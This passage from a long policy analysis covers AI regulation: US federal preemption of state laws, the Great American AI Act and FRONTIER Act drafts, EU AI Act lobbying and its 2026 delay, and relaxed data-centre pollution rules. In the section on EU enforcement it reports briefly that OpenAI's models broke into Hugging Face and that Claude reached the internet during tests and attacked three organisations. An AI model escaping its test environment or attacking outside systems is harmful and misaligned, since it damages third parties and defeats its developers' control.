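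State AI laws still differ in substance. For example, Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers and California does not, and some of the discrimination bills exempted small businesses while others covered everyone. These differences are good reasons for a national standard, but the moratorium did not include one. R Street Institute's fallback, a "learning period moratorium" on new federal and state mandates, is a version of the deferral argument.

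### The defence bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking for support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it.

Trump backed the plan in a post on 18 November. He wrote that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, that state overregulation threatened this growth, and that some states were trying to produce "Woke AI". He wanted "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

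The race argument was more prominent here than in Cruz's case for the moratorium. It also offered a reason to use a defence bill, though members of Congress sometimes add unrelated measures to such bills. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the measure had nothing to do with defence, and he saw it as a sign of how much technology companies were spending on lobbying. Neither Trump nor Scalise identified a state law that was helping China, and rules on deepfake scams or loan software would be unlikely to do so.

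Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill". In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), the liberal Center for American Progress disputed Trump's account of the economy as well as the policy. A letter to congressional leaders from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) expressed "strong opposition" to putting any such moratorium in the defence bill, and Congress left it out.

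Trump then acted without Congress. When he announced an executive order in early December, he wrote that because of the states, American AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY". That prediction was hard to reconcile with his post three weeks earlier that AI was driving the world's hottest economy, since states had already enacted hundreds of AI laws by then. The order used calmer language and relied on the patchwork argument. WLF (2026), a legal group that favours free enterprise, quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones".

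Under the draft executive order that reporters saw in November, a task force would challenge state AI laws in court, and states whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would face limits on federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so each law would stay in force unless a court struck it down or the state repealed or changed it to avoid losing money.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that many states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its frontier AI law during those six months.

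### Nelson's objection to the word "deregulation"

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who helped lead the White House science office under Biden, thinks "deregulation" is the wrong name for Trump's approach to AI. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an essay in *Science*, Nelson (2026) calls it one of the most interventionist in a generation. She accepts that the administration rescinded Biden's AI policies and pressed allies to drop their rules. But she objects that officials present the override of state authority as clearing away bureaucracy, when it concentrates power in the federal executive.

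Her description does not fit the 2025 moratorium very well, since the moratorium would have weakened the states without giving any federal agency new powers. A bank that no longer had to assess its loan software would have had one fewer rule to follow. By the definition used here, overriding a state law is deregulation even if the president also becomes more powerful. The December order fits her argument better, because Trump was using lawsuits and federal money to get what Congress had refused him.

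The best evidence for Nelson's argument came five months after her essay. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Claude Fable 5. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He calls it a "de facto licensing regime", imposed without due process for the company and on legal authority that may have been questionable. The administration had spent months attacking the burden of state laws, but its own action went further than the best known of them, California's SB 53, which does not let the state block a model.

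Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Trump has also talked of the federal government taking stakes in AI companies. In September he rejected new rules, arguing that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A company can read a published rule and challenge it in court, but it cannot easily predict what a president with that much discretion will do. Nelson is right that the government isn't leaving the industry alone.

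She may make the policy sound more planned than it was. Bullock says the administration dismissed national security concerns about AI for months and changed its attitude only after Anthropic announced another model, Mythos, in April. Even then, its first response was a voluntary programme for testing new models before release. The administration seems to have improvised the June intervention because it had prepared no rules.

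### Federal duties in exchange for state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, and would put federal duties in their place.

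A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the developer would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether the plan was adequate and the company was following it. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

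Mythos was part of the reason for this change. Bullock calls the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses unprecedented, and Trahan wrote that its announcement persuaded her to support the bill. This evidence was about a system that already existed, although people worried about the damage someone might do with it.

The need for Democratic votes also mattered. Obernolte had been looking for a Democratic partner for months, and WLF concluded that no override would pass without a bipartisan compromise. After the failures of 2025, Republicans had to offer Democrats something, and Mythos helps explain why they offered safety rules. Bullock found that the draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, a state law that the moratorium would have suspended.

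The sponsors relied mainly on the patchwork argument. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they complained of "dozens of different legal regimes". They also wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", which reverses the patchwork argument by treating the lack of a law in most states as the problem. They mentioned rivalry only briefly, warning that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests, and did not name China. On abundance, they wrote that AI's promise "alone is not a strategy".

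Bullock, who works on AI law at the research institute LawAI, adds a practical reason for federal rules. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove bad auditors, but he doubts Illinois has the staff to do this. The agency could also stop companies from publishing safety plans that satisfy the law but reveal very little, as he says Elon Musk's company xAI does in California.

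He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too much state law. Its definition of "development" included choosing what to train a model to do. A state law requiring companies to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm might therefore count as regulating development, even though the harm happens when a child uses the chatbot. No existing federal law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it.

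Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would override part of California's SB 942, on watermarks, and all of AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The duties Colorado places on banks and employers would probably have survived, because the draft spared laws on the use of AI, but its duties on the companies that make the software were less likely to survive.

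This part of the campaign best supports the critics' charge, because a federal law against catastrophe would have removed state rules on other matters. But the sponsors did not use catastrophe to argue that watermarks were unimportant, and many people worried about catastrophe opposed the deal. Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state law into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

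The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the override. A commission of House Democrats said on the day of the release that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Scalise said he would look for AI legislation from Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than from Obernolte. He told reporters he was against "any form of preventing innovation in America" and wanted to override "bad local policies", without saying which ones.

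### A narrower override

In July Trahan's office published a summary of a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models, the same subjects on which it imposes federal duties. It explicitly exempts laws that protect children and laws on how people use AI. California's watermark rule would therefore probably survive, and the bill mostly avoids conflict with laws on present harms.

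The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) also describes a new power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. For anyone who shares Nelson's concern about executive power, these limits are a considerable improvement on what happened to Fable 5.

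One definition in the bill would require auditors to judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed it. This would make the opportunity-cost argument part of the safety test. A company that expected its model to help cure cancer could claim that a substantial risk was acceptable, and the auditor would have to decide how much of the forecast to believe. As with Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay, that decision would depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

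Meanwhile, senators were writing their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September on talks between Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

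| | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Frontier AI laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, with no text yet published |
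| Main federal duties | None | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, with closer checks on the largest developers | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Only by asking a court for an injunction | Emergency orders that expire | Power to block a release |

Cruz had led the push for a moratorium that imposed no federal duties, but he was now negotiating a bill that could keep a product off the market. He still wanted to override state laws, but he would accept federal regulation in return. He said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, so in this case the prospect of catastrophe was a reason for regulation.

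The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded to that month's public warnings from inside the industry by saying that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. None of the bills in the table proposed such a moratorium.

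### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says they plan to require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Trahan intends to sponsor bills on both. Zoe Lofgren, who told California in 2024 to leave frontier AI to Congress, hopes to chair the House Science Committee and will have a chance to show that Congress can regulate it.

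The party still has to decide what should happen to state laws. A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. The commission that rejected the June draft promised its own framework by the end of the year. If the framework follows the objections to that draft, it will keep the stronger state laws. That would protect laws such as Colorado's, but it would not give companies the single standard they have sought since early 2025.

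Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for a light-touch law and hopes for rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Trump had spent a year trying to overrule state governments, but after the election he offered to work with those that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, a modest version of the abundance narrative.

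Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks AI legislation is much more likely than people expect, especially if there is a crisis. He told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year. Scalise hoped to use the same method to override the states' rules in 2025.

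## The EU AI Act: lobbying, the rules for general-purpose models, and the delay of high-risk duties

American AI companies have asked the federal government for one set of rules instead of separate rules in fifty states. The European Union's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, but some of the same companies have spent years trying to narrow or postpone it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, so the lobbying continued long after the vote.

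### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk because they can seriously affect someone's life or safety. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit, marks exams or assesses asylum claims, and AI that keeps products such as lifts safe. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and make sure a human can oversee the results. Critics such as Vallor and O'Sullivan want this kind of law.

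Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, whatever people use them for. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* says developers of these models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

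The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators then considered treating them as high-risk because someone might use them for hiring or credit decisions, and OpenAI lobbied against that.

### What OpenAI asked for

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In a seven-page paper sent that September, the company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." But it accepted that people could use GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, in high-risk ways.

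In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed an AI system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted to exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions that a person would then check. It asked to be able to update its models quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for officials to assess each change.

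Much of this happened. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave foundation models (large models that other companies build on) a shorter list of duties instead of the high-risk ones. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only help a person decide, which an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

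Altman was publicly calling for regulation, and in May 2023 he proposed licensing to the US Senate. But that same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Soon afterwards he said the company had no plans to leave.

The documents prove that OpenAI wanted lighter duties than some legislators were proposing, but they don't prove that its paper changed the law. Microsoft and Google lobbied for similar changes, and some of the requests were reasonable anyway, such as treating writing a job advert differently from rejecting an applicant.

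They are also weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they first appear. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had since spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. Someone could sincerely want licences for much stronger models and still think that GPT-3 did not belong in the same class as hiring software. The threat to leave is harder to explain this way, because Altman made it in the same month that he asked for a licensing agency. However, he may simply have preferred his own proposal to Europe's.

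Yew and Judge distinguish a pretext, which depends on what the speaker intended, from a frame, which depends only on what the speaker emphasised. In its paper, OpenAI described its safety measures at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and then objected to the high-risk label. That is clearly a frame, and an early case of offering safety techniques in place of law. It is less certain whether this was also a pretext. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the June meeting OpenAI's staff never explicitly said their safety work entitled them to lighter rules.

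Perrigo's account of the lobbying contains no prediction of extinction or abundance. OpenAI argued about the Act's categories, and officials thought it feared that overregulation would slow innovation. The case therefore fits Mulgan's description, that companies call for regulation in public and resist it in private, better than the charge that they use stories about the future to argue against it.

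### Three governments against binding rules

By late 2023 the dispute had moved to whether developers of foundation models should have any binding duties. People worried about catastrophe wanted strict ones. The Future of Life Institute (2023) told negotiators that self-regulation would not protect health, safety or fundamental rights, and asked for a new EU agency, an AI Office. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed that legislators use computing power to define a separate class of frontier models. It argued that if the class covered only a handful of developers, the duties could be stricter without burdening small companies.

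France, Germany and Italy took the opposite position in an informal paper they circulated on 18 November, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI "rather than in the technology itself". Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 ten months later.

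The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model could do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, but developers would not be fined at first. The EU might begin to design penalties only if, over an observation period of unstated length, developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the breaches. The proposal was weaker than "mandatory" suggests, though it would have made some information about each model public.

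Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn and reported that a compromise looked less likely because Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. The three governments had bargaining power because they needed only one ally to block the law. Blocking takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three had nearly half.

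Their worry about European start-ups had some basis. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become involved with the AI company Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, asked legislators not to regulate foundation models "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". It also cited Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act.

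But that figure is for a product, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing the largest models, which a firm with 50 employees is unlikely to train. Exempting the developers of those models could even hurt small firms. A start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's model has to show that its product is safe, which is harder if the model's developer has no duty to test the model or explain how it works.

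Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how they created a new category of systemic risk, with binding duties for the models in it. France, Germany and Italy had opposed both the category and the binding duties, but they kept a role for codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply until the EU has official standards.

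Fear of catastrophe probably helped to produce this result. The deal resembles what RCG and the Future of Life Institute had requested, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had mentioned the risk of extinction in her annual address that September. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank that regards longtermism as a flawed philosophy, was relieved that the Act did not mention extinction. Yet a recital (a paragraph explaining a law's purpose) in the final text lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves among the systemic risks. Legislators also had more ordinary reasons to act, since ChatGPT had made general-purpose models popular and someone had to decide how to divide compliance work between the models' developers and their customers.

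In Europe, as in California, advocates used the catastrophe narrative to support a binding law. The law's opponents relied mainly on competitiveness and the race argument, although the three governments' paper did not mention China.

### Rights as an optional risk

What happened next supports the critics better. While experts were drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models, several of the legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they wrote was "never the intention" of the deal. The Act's text supports them, since the recital that mentions biological weapons also mentions discrimination and disinformation.

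The final code of July 2025 requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. Considering discrimination is therefore no longer merely optional, but it still ranks below loss of control.

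This ranking is defensible, but only if the Act's high-risk duties take effect. Most discrimination by AI happens when an employer or a bank uses it to make a decision, and the Act covers those decisions under these duties.

### Appeals to stop the clock

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and similar uses. By 2025 companies were asking the EU to "stop the clock". Meta's German subsidiary argued that a pause would keep future AI innovation in Europe from being stopped, according to its entry in Germany's official register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Facebook Germany GmbH*, 2026). The subsidiary sent its first paper on the subject to the German digital ministry in May 2025. In July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission replied that there would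 be no pause.

Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology firms were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than in 2023. In the first half of 2025 they declared 378 meetings with the Commission and members of Parliament, about two a day. AI was a frequent subject, but these totals cover all digital policy, and the number of meetings does not establish who persuaded whom.

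On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties after all, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a package to simplify digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that members of Parliament from several groups, including The Left and the centrist Renew, intended to vote against it. One proposal, made only weeks after a fake video showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, would have delayed the labelling of AI-generated content until 2027.

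In a two-page paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, Meta went further and asked for a pause until at least August 2028 that would include the rules for general-purpose models. The company sent the paper to the German digital ministry on 26 March 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026). Meta said the pause would leave time for a "competitiveness-driven review".

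The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* relays a report that talks collapsed in the spring mainly over AI in machinery and medical devices, a final obstacle that had little to do with the issues above. Parliament approved a compromise on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the resulting law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

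### What the EU adopted in 2026

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
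| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, many governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and starting on time risked a significant increase in costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also attributes the delay to the need to have standards ready before the duties begin.

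This form of the deferral argument concerns missing paperwork instead of future AI. Standards turn a general duty, such as keeping bias low, into steps that an engineer can follow. A company could try to comply without them, but it would risk paying for work it later had to redo. The excuse about authorities is weaker, because national governments were responsible for setting them up, did not do it, and then voted for a delay partly for that reason.

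The fear of missing a technological revolution was more prominent in the surrounding politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already described the EU as turning from regulation towards innovation, partly out of concern that strict rules could leave it behind in the AI race. The regulation mentions innovation and competitiveness, but not as its main reason for the new dates. Late standards and concern about competitiveness may both explain the delay. Governments worried about competitiveness were probably more willing to respond to the late standards with a long postponement than with more staff or a short period of lenient enforcement.

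Everyone in the dispute claimed to want legal certainty. Meta said a delay would provide it, while *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, warned that a delay would increase uncertainty. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had reason to agree with the Chamber. The final law at least sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, whereas the Commission had wanted them to start once standards were available, and no later than those same dates.

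The delay may last longer in practice than the table suggests. If a hiring program is on the market before the duties begin, its maker can keep selling it to private employers without meeting those duties until its design changes significantly. The delay therefore extends this exemption to products released during the extra sixteen months. Software changes often, so many programs may lose the exemption quickly, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant design changes.

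The reference site page *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* stresses that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. That is nearly right, but companies already had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, and the Omnibus requires companies only to support their learning, without guaranteeing any level of knowledge.

In the same law, legislators responded to a documented harm by banning AI systems that "undress" people in photographs. In its March paper, Meta had asked for an exception for developers with effective safeguards, and the final ban exempts general image generators with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. But Parliament had drafted its exception before Meta endorsed it, so the exemption is poor evidence of Meta's influence.

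### The Commission's powers over large models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

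The powers may be narrower than they look, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the law covers such cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers the attacks, Europe will have the same gap as California, where SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

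For now, the Commission can fine a company whose model might escape its control, but nobody can enforce the Act's duties on a company whose software screens job applicants. This is very close to what the critics predicted. Rejected applicants can still use discrimination and data protection law, but they may lack the evidence that the Act's checks would supply. Borrowers would have the same problem without Colorado's SB 205.

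The critics' explanation fits less well. Nobody seems to have argued that hiring software could wait because superintelligence was more urgent. Meta wanted to postpone both sets of rules, so it was not offering to accept the duties on large models in exchange for a delay elsewhere. The code of practice for large models was also finished, while the standards for the high-risk duties were not. The first likely investigations under the systemic-risk rules concern attacks that have already happened, so enforcement would not be limited to hypothetical dangers.

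## Data centres: promised climate benefits and relaxed environmental rules

AI companies also have to follow rules that legislators wrote long before ChatGPT, such as limits on air pollution from the power plants that supply their data centres. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued against limiting AI to meet climate targets. "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway," he said, according to ITPro, adding that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

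Others in the industry had made similar promises. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes an essay from the month before in which Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI and abundant energy. Google's chief sustainability officer and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group came closer to a policy demand when they wrote that enabling AI through "smart policy decisions" might be one of the most effective climate actions available (Brandt and Lesser, 2023).

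Google also claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) traced that figure to a 2021 blog post by Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in an April 2025 policy roadmap aimed at the EU.

### What Schmidt's bet needs

Schmidt may be right that the world will miss its climate targets, but that does not make extra emissions harmless. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, so missing a target narrowly is better than missing it by a lot. His bet pays off only if three things are true:

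1. AI cuts emissions by more than its data centres add.
2. The cuts come soon enough to make up for the carbon dioxide that builds up in the meantime.
3. The cuts depend on the data centres that a rule would constrain. If software on ordinary servers would deliver them anyway, exempting a new data centre adds pollution and gains nothing for the climate.

Schmidt gave no numbers for any of these. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asked whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet.

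### What the Trump administration relaxed

In July 2025, the same month as the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) told agencies to find ways to exempt more projects from full environmental review and to consult on endangered species once for ten years of construction instead of project by project. It also opened federal land to developers. Although it waived no pollution limit itself, it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its rules on air, water and toxic substances wherever they affected these projects.

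Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, describes what the EPA had done by September 2026:

| EPA measure | What it changes | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of January 2026 | Would exempt portable gas turbines from the rules for stationary ones | Adopted, but has no effect until the EPA sets separate standards for portable turbines |
| Proposal of May 2026 | Lets developers do more building before they have a permit | Proposed |
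| Guidance of July 2026 | Places power plants with no grid connection outside the Acid Rain Program, which restricts sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides | In use |
| Proposal on smaller pollution sources | Ends federal minimum requirements for public participation in their permits | Proposed |

The last proposal could affect many data centres. One permit lets the developer VoltaGrid emit 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 50 tons that would make it a major source with stricter controls. Environmental groups allege that companies divide or limit their projects to stay below such thresholds. If the proposal becomes law, states could grant permits like this one without consulting the neighbours. The proposal would also cover the clusters of diesel generators around data centres, according to *The EPA wants to make data centre pollution disclosure optional* (Stanciuc, 2026).

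Officials did not justify any of these measures by saying that AI would fix the climate. Trump's order cites technological dominance, national security, prosperity and scientific leadership, and its list of eligible power equipment includes equipment for coal and gas but not for wind or solar. In the press release on the July guidance, an EPA (2026) official said the country had to maintain its "artificial intelligence dominance" while protecting households from higher electricity bills. When Harder asked the White House whether its policies might increase pollution, a spokesman talked about growth and beating China.

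Officials therefore justify relaxing these rules mostly with the race argument, along with ordinary economic growth. The July guidance also has a legal basis that doesn't depend on any forecast. The EPA reads the Clean Air Act as applying the Acid Rain Program only to plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy, and plants with no grid connection do neither.

Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's climate law centre, called Trump's approach "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that fast construction and strong environmental safeguards are compatible. They can be, but a developer who starts building before getting a permit has a strong reason to resist changes that officials or neighbours ask for later.

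It is also unclear how much time the changes would save. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks. Faster air permits would not increase the supply of turbines. The agency does recommend shorter permitting times, so it agrees with the administration that slow permitting is part of the problem.

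### The promised cuts in tonnes

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's demand. It also projects that the resulting emissions will reach about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2035, roughly double the 180 million tonnes it estimated in 2025.

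The promised cuts are much larger. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could reduce emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. These include software that adjusts a building's heating and cooling, which can save around 10 per cent of the energy, and software that plans more efficient routes for vehicles.

That estimate assumes widespread adoption, and the agency warns that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure it. Without better data, skills and infrastructure, the total effect could be marginal. Some of the savings could also disappear if, for example, self-driving cars draw people away from public transport.

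Comparing 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings with 350 million tonnes of emissions favours AI but leaves out Schmidt's third condition. Data centres are on course to add about 170 million tonnes a year by 2035 (350 minus 180). To offset that increase, the savings that people actually achieve *because of* the new data centres must be at least 12 per cent of the 1,400 million tonnes (170 divided by 1,400).

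If people achieve half the possible savings and a tenth of those depend on the new data centres, the benefit is 70 million tonnes, 100 million less than the added emissions. If half of the achieved savings depend on the new data centres, the benefit is 350 million tonnes, about twice the added emissions. Joshi cites an IEA estimate that the servers most associated with AI account for about half the growth in demand to 2030. Counting only that half would lower the threshold to about 6 per cent.

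Nobody seems to have measured how much of the saving depends on new data centres. The share may well be small, since the estimate covers applications that already existed in 2025.

Schmidt has a better argument if he is betting on discoveries, which the IEA left out of its estimate. The world emits about 35,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from burning fuel, so a discovery that cut this by 1 per cent would offset the projected emissions of every data centre in 2035. A large enough discovery could also come late and still make up for the earlier increase in emissions. If data-centre emissions rise steadily, the increase adds up to about 850 million tonnes over ten years, and a discovery that saved 1,400 million tonnes a year would offset that in just over seven months.

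But nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, or whether an air-pollution rule would delay it. IEA analysts writing in the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia think people overstate both the risk that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the chance that AI alone will solve it.

### Which kind of AI helps the climate

Most of the applications in the IEA's estimate are conventional machine learning, such as programs that predict how much wind a turbine will get or spot methane leaks in satellite images. Much of the new demand comes from generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Joshi cites scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as other AI in 2030. David Rolnick, who helped found the research group Climate Change AI, says of conventional machine learning and generative AI, "We can have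 the former without the latter".

Joshi tested how often people who promise climate benefits blur this distinction. In September and October 2025 he collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, and sorted them by the type of AI and the best evidence each cited. He classed 150 as claims about "traditional" AI and four as claims about consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one was about helping programmers write code faster.

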